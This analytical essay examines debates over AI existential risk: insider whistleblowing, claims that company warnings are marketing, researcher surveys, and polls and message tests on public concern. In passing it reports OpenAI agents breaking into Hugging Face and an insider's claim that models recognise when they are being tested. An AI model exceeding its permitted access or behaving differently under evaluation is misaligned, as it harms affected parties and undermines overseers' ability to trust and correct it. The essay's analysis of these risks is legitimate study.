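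In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which asks which stories about AI nobody is telling. The interviewees thought that technology companies, popular media and science fiction writers told most of the stories, and that these presented AI as either a cure for everything or a threat. They wanted stories about everyday matters such as care for elderly people, cooking, conservation and friendship, which they thought were missing. One spoke of a "story crisis". Chubb and colleagues note that they studied the interviewees' beliefs about the stories, not the stories themselves. All 25 were academics, so they could only report at second hand what a care worker or a patient might want to say.

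Several of the four grounds support hearing from people outside the West. The Kenyan contractors who did traumatic work for OpenAI know firsthand the harm that building a chatbot can involve, and their own government had no part in designing the chatbot. Kaspersen and Leins cite the researcher Abeba Birhane, who warned against accepting a single hyped story about a technology before importing it. A country that buys its AI from abroad is in a poor position to correct mistakes, and may have laws, languages and public services that the developers never considered. Chubb and colleagues also found little research on the stories people tell about AI outside the English-speaking world.

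Including a wider range of people is not enough if the question stays the same. In October 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) presented five Australian experts' answers to the question in its title. This took the discussion away from Silicon Valley, and any newspaper could easily copy the format with a historian or a union official on the list. But each expert still had to begin with existential risk, so in Bender's terms they were new people in the same box. An editor could let some of the experts choose the question, though readers then couldn't compare the answers.

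### What keeps insiders from speaking

If insiders know things that others don't, it matters whether they are free to say them. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were most of their wealth. The agreement also forbade people who signed it to mention that it existed. After the report, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and the company released former employees from the promise.

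A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies know things about the risks that governments and the public do not, and have little obligation to share what they know. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law. They wanted companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous channel for raising such concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after that channel had failed.

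California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, turned part of this into law. It forbids the largest developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger, and requires them to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it protects reports to the authorities or to people with responsibility inside the company. It would probably give little protection to someone who trains models and writes a post on X, as Coxon did.

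Legal threats are only part of the explanation. Kaspersen and Leins wrote in 2022 that many insiders with private concerns would not speak publicly because they feared their employers would sideline or fire them. They compared this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bankers sent the journalist Gillian Tett anonymous emails about risks that nobody discussed openly. Their main example from AI is Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after co-writing the *Stochastic Parrots* paper and complaining about biased language in training data, though Google maintained that she had resigned. Her case shows that insiders have also faced consequences for speaking about present-day harms.

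By July 2026, much of the fear of talking about existential risk had evidently gone. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. Lichtenberg counted more than 1,100 signatories, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, and The Next Web later reported roughly 1,400. Signing with a thousand colleagues is safer than signing alone, and safer still when some company leaders have signed. The signatories used their technical knowledge to describe the problem and asked the government to act on it, which is close to the division of labour that the four grounds suggest. But the letter drew far less attention than Coxon did two months later.

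An Anthropic team leader can now say under his own name that AI might kill everyone and keep his job. It is probably still much harder for an employee to say that a particular manager skipped a particular test. In his post, Hubinger gave an alarming number and said his company was trying its best, neither of which required him to disclose anything confidential. The public has heard a lot about what insiders fear, but it would learn more from hearing about specific failures that only they have witnessed.

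## The claim that warnings serve company interests

In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (October 2026), Josh Marshall, who runs the political news site Talking Points Memo, calls it bizarre that the AI industry describes its product as essential and inevitable while giving it a significant chance of exterminating everyone. A popular explanation is that the warnings are good for business. Jacob Coxon evidently expected this response when he resigned from Anthropic. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces.

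His denial is weak evidence, since a marketer would say the same. A better test is to work out what companies and their staff would do if the explanation were true, and compare that with what they have done.

### Three versions and what they predict

People who say that warnings serve company interests mean at least three different things. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has worried about AI for many years, distinguished them in October 2026 on Astral Codex Ten and rejected them all.

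| Version | How a warning would help the company | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Customers and investors infer that a system able to kill everyone can also do office work | Executives sound more frightened in public than in private, staff stop warning once they leave, and money follows the warnings |
| Diversion | Newspapers write about extinction instead of plagiarism or water use | Companies warn about the future and draw attention away from their own recent failures |
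| Shutting out rivals | Governments decide that only a few large firms can be trusted with AI | Companies lobby for rules that competitors would struggle to obey, and resist rules that bind mainly themselves |

A company could also profit from a warning that its staff gave in good faith. Proof that the staff were sincere would rule out a plot but not a benefit to the company.

The advertising version of the claim does badly on its first two predictions. By Coxon's account, executives sound calmer in public than in private, the opposite of what an advertiser would do. People also keep warning after they leave the companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. He said this in a series of interviews that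 Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed with current and former employees.

In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Companies don't usually advertise by asking to delay their next product, but a company gives up little by calling for everybody to slow down until everybody agrees to it. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much slowing down depends on coordination, and that they could stop on their own.

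The prediction about money is harder to test. Swoboda and colleagues saw no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment boom after 2022. A rise or fall in the companies' value in the autumn of 2026 would not settle the question, because investors had other news to react to, such as the mathematical papers OpenAI published on 6 October. Isolating the effect of the warnings would require comparing companies that warn with otherwise similar companies that don't, and there are too few of either.

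The diversion version of the claim adds a motive to the distraction hypothesis, under which companies use warnings to hide their own failures. The warnings of that September fit this version poorly. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explained the fears of Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger by pointing to the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so the warnings reminded readers of a documented failure at one of the companies that supposedly wanted to hide such failures. They did not draw similar attention to harms unrelated to loss of control, such as plagiarism.

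Companies can deflect blame for present-day harms without mentioning extinction. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed the wording of 75 public safety documents from three chatbot companies. They found that the companies describe risk as wide-ranging and urgent, and spread responsibility among themselves, their users and governments without making clear who is accountable. One OpenAI document they mention promotes safety by teaching teenagers to understand AI. If a chatbot harms a teenager, that approach makes the teenager's education part of the problem.

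The version about shutting out rivals, a form of regulatory capture, is more plausible. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable AI systems, and large companies could meet licensing requirements more easily than small ones. De and colleagues note that in the same testimony he said the benefits of OpenAI's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks", and they call the companies' appeals for regulation selective.

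The companies were less keen on regulation once lawmakers wrote actual rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk by default. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. The opposition from OpenAI, the company best known for warning Congress, looks self-interested. But it fits poorly with the theory that warnings serve company interests, because fear of catastrophe had produced a bill that burdened the largest companies and left most start-ups alone.

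Rules can hurt large rivals too. A rule that holds developers responsible for what other people do with their models would hurt Meta, which has released models for anyone to download, more than it would hurt OpenAI. This suggests looking at who would gain from each proposed rule rather than whether the company proposing it sounds afraid.

Politicians did not give the companies a protected market in the autumn of 2026. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, while President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Critics of regulatory capture had feared that companies would police themselves. But NDTV Profit (2026) lists Meta among the six, and Meta's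 leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement, so a company did not need to have issued such warnings to be invited.

### Whether independent experts worry as much

Alexander's first argument against all three versions is that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those with ties. He names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people who left the companies, including Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

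People who have left AI companies are useful evidence against the claim that warnings are advertising, but they are not fully independent. Hinton was at Google until 2023, and Kokotajlo and Coxon developed their views at least partly among colleagues who shared them. Alexander is also a party to the dispute because he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity.

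His better evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the method. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

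In its main question, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 percent, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 18.3 percent. AI Impacts also put two variants of the question to other respondents. Across all three wordings, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. These estimates cover more than extinction, since someone who expects humans to survive without any say in their future could also give a high figure.

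The answers depend somewhat on the wording, as the earlier rounds show most clearly.

| Round | What respondents estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Chance that the long-run effect of machines better than humans at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
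| 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
| 2024 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

The 2023 medians cannot all describe one consistent view, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways together. Each wording went to different people, and naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* stresses how close the answers were, and treats the range from 5 to 10 percent as a sign that the finding is robust.

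The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 also overstates the change in responses. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in answers around the middle can move the median from 5 to 10 percent. The mean rose only from 16.2 percent in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3 percent in 2024.

Questions about timing gave a much stranger result. Researchers in the 2024 round gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an even chance that by 2098 every occupation could be automated. The two events are nearly the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Because the method can produce such different dates for similar events, the difference between answers of 5 and 10 percent doesn't tell us much.

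Nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, and those who did may have been the more worried ones. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 round may have had an alarmist bias. AI Impacts is not neutral on the subject, and one of its blog posts is titled "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes". The Harvard study shows how far self-selection might go, since people who came to a public event on existential risk from AI put the chance at 50 percent on average before the event began. The wording and date of the two studies also differed, so self-selection does not explain the whole gap between the attendees and the researchers.

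Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely than others to reply to the 2023 survey, and report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most replied at similar rates. Such a check can compare groups that are identifiable in advance, but it can't reveal the opinions of people who never answered. Suppose everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation thought the risk negligible, which is far too pessimistic an assumption. The 51 percent who saw at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would still be roughly 760 published researchers, or about 4 percent of those invited.

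Alexander's argument needs only some of this evidence. The survey supports the claim that serious worry is common outside the companies, especially since AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents staff of the leading companies, who now publish less. It also dates from well before the warnings of 2026, so those warnings cannot have caused the answers. But the headline figures don't separate academics from company employees, so they can't show that the two groups are equally concerned.

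He also cites the 72 percent of respondents who wanted more priority for AI safety research. This is weaker evidence about extinction, because "AI safety research" covers a lot. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey, defined it to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, and 68 percent of the researchers surveyed wanted more of it.

Only 3 percent of experts in the University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, and it did not make the top ten, according to Responsible AI UK. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, against 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents also split almost evenly over whether AI should develop faster (34 percent) or more slowly (34 percent) than it does now, so a researcher who puts the chance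 of catastrophe at 10 percent may not want what Amodei asked for.

The expert panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave more alarming answers. Its 272 members rated 18 of 24 kinds of risk as more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic effects by 2030. Only nine of them worked at a frontier AI company, so company pay can't explain the ratings. But nearly all the panelists had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people rarely choose such work if they think the risks are trivial.

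### Whether the fear came before the companies

Alexander also argues that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke on a podcast about getting rival developers to cooperate. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2014, Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".

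This makes it very hard to believe that they invented the fear to sell chatbots. Musk is the weakest of the three cases because he had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. Still, a small investor would gain little by calling the technology demonic.

Despite these dates, the companies may still have used a sincere fear to their advantage. In the same 2015 text, Altman called for regulation that would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Anyone who then starts a company and counts himself among the good guys has a principled reason to want rules that favour it. This is close to the third version of the claim, but involves no deceit. A founder who believes that the wrong winner could destroy the world may lobby harder for an advantage than one who only wants to be rich.

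Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Companies with dangerous products have usually denied the danger, as tobacco companies did for decades. A company that announces it may kill everyone gives people a reason to stop it. In mid-September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, a *Politico* poll of 2,064 American adults found 48 percent in favour of pausing AI development and 31 percent against, Blaze Media reported. Sanders's bill would have banned what the leading companies say they are trying to build.

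Yet the cost had so far been modest, because the president was on the other side. The warnings may also help companies attract and keep researchers, a benefit that none of the three versions mentions. Companies compete for researchers, and some of the best want to work on making AI safe. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. A company that denied the danger would find it harder to keep him.

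Companies do foolish things, so the fact that a strategy would backfire makes it less likely that executives chose it but doesn't rule it out. Alexander calls all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". That is fair for the story that companies plotted to invent the danger, but too strong for the claim that they favour whichever response to a real fear suits them.

### Sincere and mistaken

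Even if Alexander is right about every motive, he has only shown that the people who warn are honest. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the possibility that a warning can be sincere but mistaken. Critics and supporters of the warnings both sometimes treat the absence of a plot as proof that the danger is real.

Someone at an AI company can overestimate the risk of extinction without acting in bad faith. A person who already expects superintelligence is more likely to apply to Anthropic and, once hired, works with others who expect it too. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability of extinction rests on judgement, with no past cases to correct it, that person won't learn from the work if their estimate is too high, and a sceptic at another company won't learn if theirs is too low.

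The insiders' estimates differ so widely that some are probably far off. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Hubinger's is over 10 percent within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving gives 50 percent, with no date. Differences in the questions explain part of the spread, but probably not all of it, and nobody has suggested that Williams is less sincere than Hubinger.

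Alexander uses the long history of these fears to show that they are sincere, but it is ambiguous evidence that they are accurate. Amodei was worried in 2013, before today's language models existed, so those models can't have been his original reason. Either he saw early what others missed, or he has interpreted each new system through a belief he already held. The early believers' good record in predicting what AI could do favours the first explanation, but that record does not extend to predicting that AI would escape control.

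### When a motive matters

Whether a speaker's financial interests matter depends on what the listener is asked to accept. Those interests can't change whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. If Hubinger argues that companies are building systems they can't reliably control, and that such systems could take power, a listener can examine each step. But if he simply says that the risk is over 10 percent, the listener has to trust his judgement, and it is reasonable to ask what might have biased it.

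Many warnings combine testimony with argument. Coxon's claim that models now recognise when they are being tested is testimony about what happens inside a laboratory, and it can also be a premise in an argument. Until outsiders confirm the claim, his interests matter to whether readers should believe it, but they don't affect whether the reasoning that follows from it is valid.

A simple calculation shows how much to discount testimony. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) that a danger is real, then hears one statement about it. How much the statement should change that estimate depends on how likely the speaker was to make it if the danger is real, compared with how likely they were to make it if it is not.

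| Speaker and statement | Would say it if the danger is real | Would say it if it is not | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful outsider who warns | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Employee who warns | 90% | 60% | about 14% |
| Investor who reassures | 60% | 90% | about 7% |

The employee's warning is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than the outsider's. The 60 percent could reflect greed, or a sincere belief that everyone in the office shares but that didn't come from the facts. Both weaken the warning equally for the listener, so proving that an employee is honest doesn't restore its full weight, and giving up shares, as Coxon did, rules out only greed.

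Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind seems to accept this. SMARTmania reports that she invited viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her. The choice of interviewees is another reason for caution, since Palisade found them through its own contacts, members of safety teams are over-represented, and people with something to say were the most likely to agree.

The investor in the last row has many real counterparts. Marc Andreessen, whose p(doom) is zero, invests in AI companies. One of the four researchers who argued in *Noema* for a high bar was a vice president at Google. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and he runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander points out. Anyone who discounts Hubinger's views because of his employer also has to discount LeCun's because of his company, and regulation to prevent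 catastrophe would probably cost LeCun more than it would cost a professor.

Alexander's test should apply to LeCun too. He dismissed the danger for years before he founded the company, which suggests he means it, though he was working for Meta at the time. Like Amodei, he can be sincere and still be wrong.

Altman has belonged to both groups on the same day, when he asked the Senate for regulation and told it that the benefits of AI far exceeded the risks. People outside the industry have interests as well, though usually smaller ones, so discounting everyone with something at stake would leave almost nobody to listen to. Campaigners who warn of human extinction raise money from donors who fear it, groups that study bias depend on foundations that care about it, and a columnist who has called AI a bubble for years would hurt his reputation by changing his mind.

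Discounting a claim because of the speaker's interests doesn't refute the argument for it. Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people to run its power stations. That point is no weaker because one of them worked for Google, and readers can check how far companies have automated power stations since. For questions that only insiders can answer, outside investigators such as METR and Redwood Research are a better guide than anyone's motives, although SMARTmania notes that the two examined the Hugging Face case at OpenAI's invitation.

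## Which messages move the public

A sincere, well-founded warning can still fail to move the public. Pollsters mainly measure the reaction by concern and salience. Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked directly. Salience is how high they rank it against other issues, often without prompting. Campaigners who want new laws need both, because few people write to a politician about an issue they rank low.

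### How far apart concern and salience are

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late September, 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

Few Americans, however, name technology as the country's most important problem. Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 American adults in July and asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offered no list, and people could give more than one answer. The government or poor leadership came first with 28 percent, followed by immigration with 12 percent. Less than half a percent named the advancement of computers or technology. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of the answers, puts that figure at 1 percent or less in every month from March to September 2026.

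Some worries about AI may be recorded under other categories, since an interviewer could file "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment. But only 1 percent named unemployment in July, so there can't be many such cases.

How salient AI looks also depends on how much help the question gives. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collected several polls from the weeks before the November elections, and two of them belong between the extremes:

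| What pollsters asked | Pollster and date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the country's most important problem? (no list) | Gallup, September | 1% named computers or technology |
| How important is the construction of data centres to your vote for Congress? | Gallup, 1–19 October | 30% said extremely important |
| Which issues are among the most important to your vote? | AP-NORC, 8–12 October | 35% named AI |
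| Are you concerned about AI as a threat to human survival? | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 73% were concerned |

The 35 percent is far lower than the figures for other issues in the same question. The economy got 85 percent, the cost of living 84, health care 69 and the war with Iran 64. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) likewise found that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities.

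Senior congressional staff had a similar impression. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, 93 percent of respondents put inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, and 6 percent included AI or data centres. They were guessing at voters' priorities, but they advise lawmakers on what voters want.

People who fear AI can still worry more about paying the rent, and they can still enjoy using it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. In the survey, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

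### The best and worst of four messages

Concern is already this high, so campaigners want to know which messages would turn it into action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction was the wrong subject to lead with. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

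They used a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which works like this:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picks the most compelling and the least compelling.
2. The respondent does this 15 times, with a new random set each time.
3. All the respondents together see 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages, so each of the 18 appears about 3,540 times.
4. The researchers compare how often people picked each message as best and as worst.

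A simple count is enough to show how the scoring works. Suppose a message appears 200 times, and people pick it as best 80 times and as worst 30 times. Its score is

(80 − 30) / 200 = 0.25.

A message that people always picked as best would score 1, and one they always picked as worst would score −1. If people chose at random, they would pick the message as best and as worst about 50 times each, and it would score about zero. Analysts often fit a statistical model to the choices instead of counting them, but the principle is the same.

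The method has an advantage over ratings like those in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments because it makes people choose. With 3,540 showings, chance would typically move a score by only about 0.02 either way, so sampling error can't explain a large gap between two messages.

But the scores are only relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of the 18 messages average zero however good or bad the messages are. A respondent who would sign a petition after reading any of them gives the same kind of answer as one who would never sign anything. The test can therefore show that people prefer a message about jobs to the alternatives, but not that it persuades them. It also can't show that anybody changed their mind, because nobody recorded what respondents thought beforehand.

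Trippenbach and colleagues say they wanted to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. But they recorded only people's choices between messages on a screen, not whether anyone acted, and people are poor judges of what they will do later.

A direct test would show each person one message or none, then count how many sign a petition. Suppose 5 percent sign without seeing a message and 8 percent sign after seeing a good one. By the usual standards, a researcher would need about 1,050 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. Testing six themes against a control group would take about 7,400 people, seven times as many as Trippenbach and colleagues had, which helps explain why campaigners choose MaxDiff.

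### What people chose

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied less than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it says the theme did worst "across all demographics". Respondents aged 25 to 34 liked the messages about inequality most, and messages about weapons did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

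The test used only three messages per theme, so one bad message can pull down a theme's average. One mental health message was a short story about an AI therapist that made a patient doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that the theme averaged below zero, and without it the average would have been zero. Someone might also write a better extinction message than the three tested. Trippenbach and colleagues did find that the theme mattered more than the tactic, such as telling a story or citing a consensus, but they admit that they could compare only a few messages.

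Trippenbach and colleagues all work for organisations that campaign or help others to campaign. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and their co-authors are at the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take existential risk seriously and had no obvious wish to find that warnings about it have little effect, which makes the result more credible. But Seismic had surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, before the test, and had picked out jobs and relationships, including children's, as promising subjects. The researchers may have unintentionally written better messages on those subjects, even though they kept all the messages to a similar length.

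The levels of concern in the June survey also do not precisely predict the ranking of messages. Across the five countries, 60 percent were worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs, yet jobs ranked ahead of children in the American test. The three-point difference is limited evidence because the countries and questions differ.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups point to a more serious problem with the recommendation. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue and thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The most compelling theme may therefore lead people to sign up for a course rather than write to their representative. Children might be a better theme for campaigners, since parents are used to asking governments to protect children from products.

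An average can also hide the people who matter most to a movement. Extinction could come last overall even if one person in twenty found it the most compelling subject, and one in twenty American adults is more than ten million people. Trippenbach and colleagues looked for such minorities by sorting the June survey's respondents into 20 groups according to their attitudes. They recommend two groups that are unusually willing to take civic action. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly and fear for their own jobs. The "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million people in the five countries, are older and more affluent, and worry about society as a whole. The World Guardians think of AI's existential risks alongside dangers such as war, so extinction warnings might work better with them than with the average respondent.

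### Which dangers people fear most

Other polls support part of the ranking. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 Americans, found that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, drew the same conclusion from his university's poll, saying that Americans were "much more worried" about human misuse. This fits the test, in which weapons of mass destruction beat existential risk although both are about mass death, perhaps because people have long experience of what other people do with weapons.

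People seem to worry more about job losses across the country than about losing their own jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. CBS News likewise reports that workers tended to expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs, but that more of them expected it to make their own work easier than harder.

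### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues use three ideas from psychology to explain why extinction warnings are weak. They acknowledge that applying these ideas to AI is "inferential", because they have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms operate there.

**Avoiding thoughts of death.** Terror management theory holds that people reminded of their own death cling to their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. Trippenbach and colleagues expect a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch people's attention and then make most of them dismiss it.

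Avoidance of death is the least convincing of the three explanations, because some of the evidence in the paper points the other way. The surge in public interest that Trippenbach and colleagues admire most followed news of teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. People searched for this news in large numbers even though it was about death. The paper also discusses *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced opinion and policy. It says the film succeeded because audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but then lack of experience explains the difference between nuclear war and AI, and avoidance of death adds little.

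**Misjudging exponential growth.** People tend to underestimate anything that repeatedly doubles. Suppose an AI system can finish tasks that take a person up to one hour, and that this limit doubles every four months. Someone who sees it rise from one hour to two and expects it to keep rising by an hour every four months will predict a limit of seven hours after two years, but it will be 64. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to the public.

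Psychologists have good evidence for the bias, even among highly educated people, and it could well explain why people expect dangerous AI later than some researchers do. But it doesn't explain the ranking, because someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how many jobs it will take. Disbelief also doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In the YouGov survey, conducted the same month as the message test, a majority thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

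People remember information better when they connect it with themselves, which is called the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so warnings about one lack a connection to personal experience, but many people have lost a job or worried about a child.

This explanation fits the results best, but it stretches the original finding, which is about memory, not what people will campaign for. Some results also count against a strictly personal account. Childless respondents ranked the messages about children second, and people aged 65 and over were among the most receptive to messages about jobs, although many of them must have retired. The difference between worry about everyone's jobs and worry about one's own is another such result. Messages seem to work when people can picture the harm happening to somebody, even if they don't expect to suffer it themselves. A story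 about one dismissed translator would help them do that, and so might a story about one frightened engineer.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after three reported deaths, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In August 2025, after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, searches for "AI regulation" rose too, for the first time. The timing is striking, but searches measure curiosity, not support for any law. The study also compares three news events with a general idea, and the results might have looked different if the extinction warnings had come with an event of their own.

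### An hour with the other message

In March 2026 an audience at Harvard spent about an hour on the slogan that Trippenbach and colleagues had expected people to dismiss. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

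For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience, and 89 of about 180 people completed both surveys. They were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose by one of the seven available bands, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

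The people who moved were mostly newcomers to the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All four groups started from similar estimates. Newcomers may have changed their estimates more because the arguments were new to them, or because they had less reason to distrust a confident speaker. The two experts who became less worried are too few to support a conclusion.

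The result is evidence against the idea that blunt talk of everybody dying makes people recoil, since none of the 15 near-newcomers lowered their estimate. But people who avoid the subject of death are unlikely to attend a lecture with that title. Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a 2023 poll of American voters and about 40 percent in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The polls are from different years, but this was clearly not a typical audience.

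The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and it did not survey the audience again a month later. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey, and this speaker was also one of the two researchers. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their views, the average rise would be about 4 points instead of about 6.

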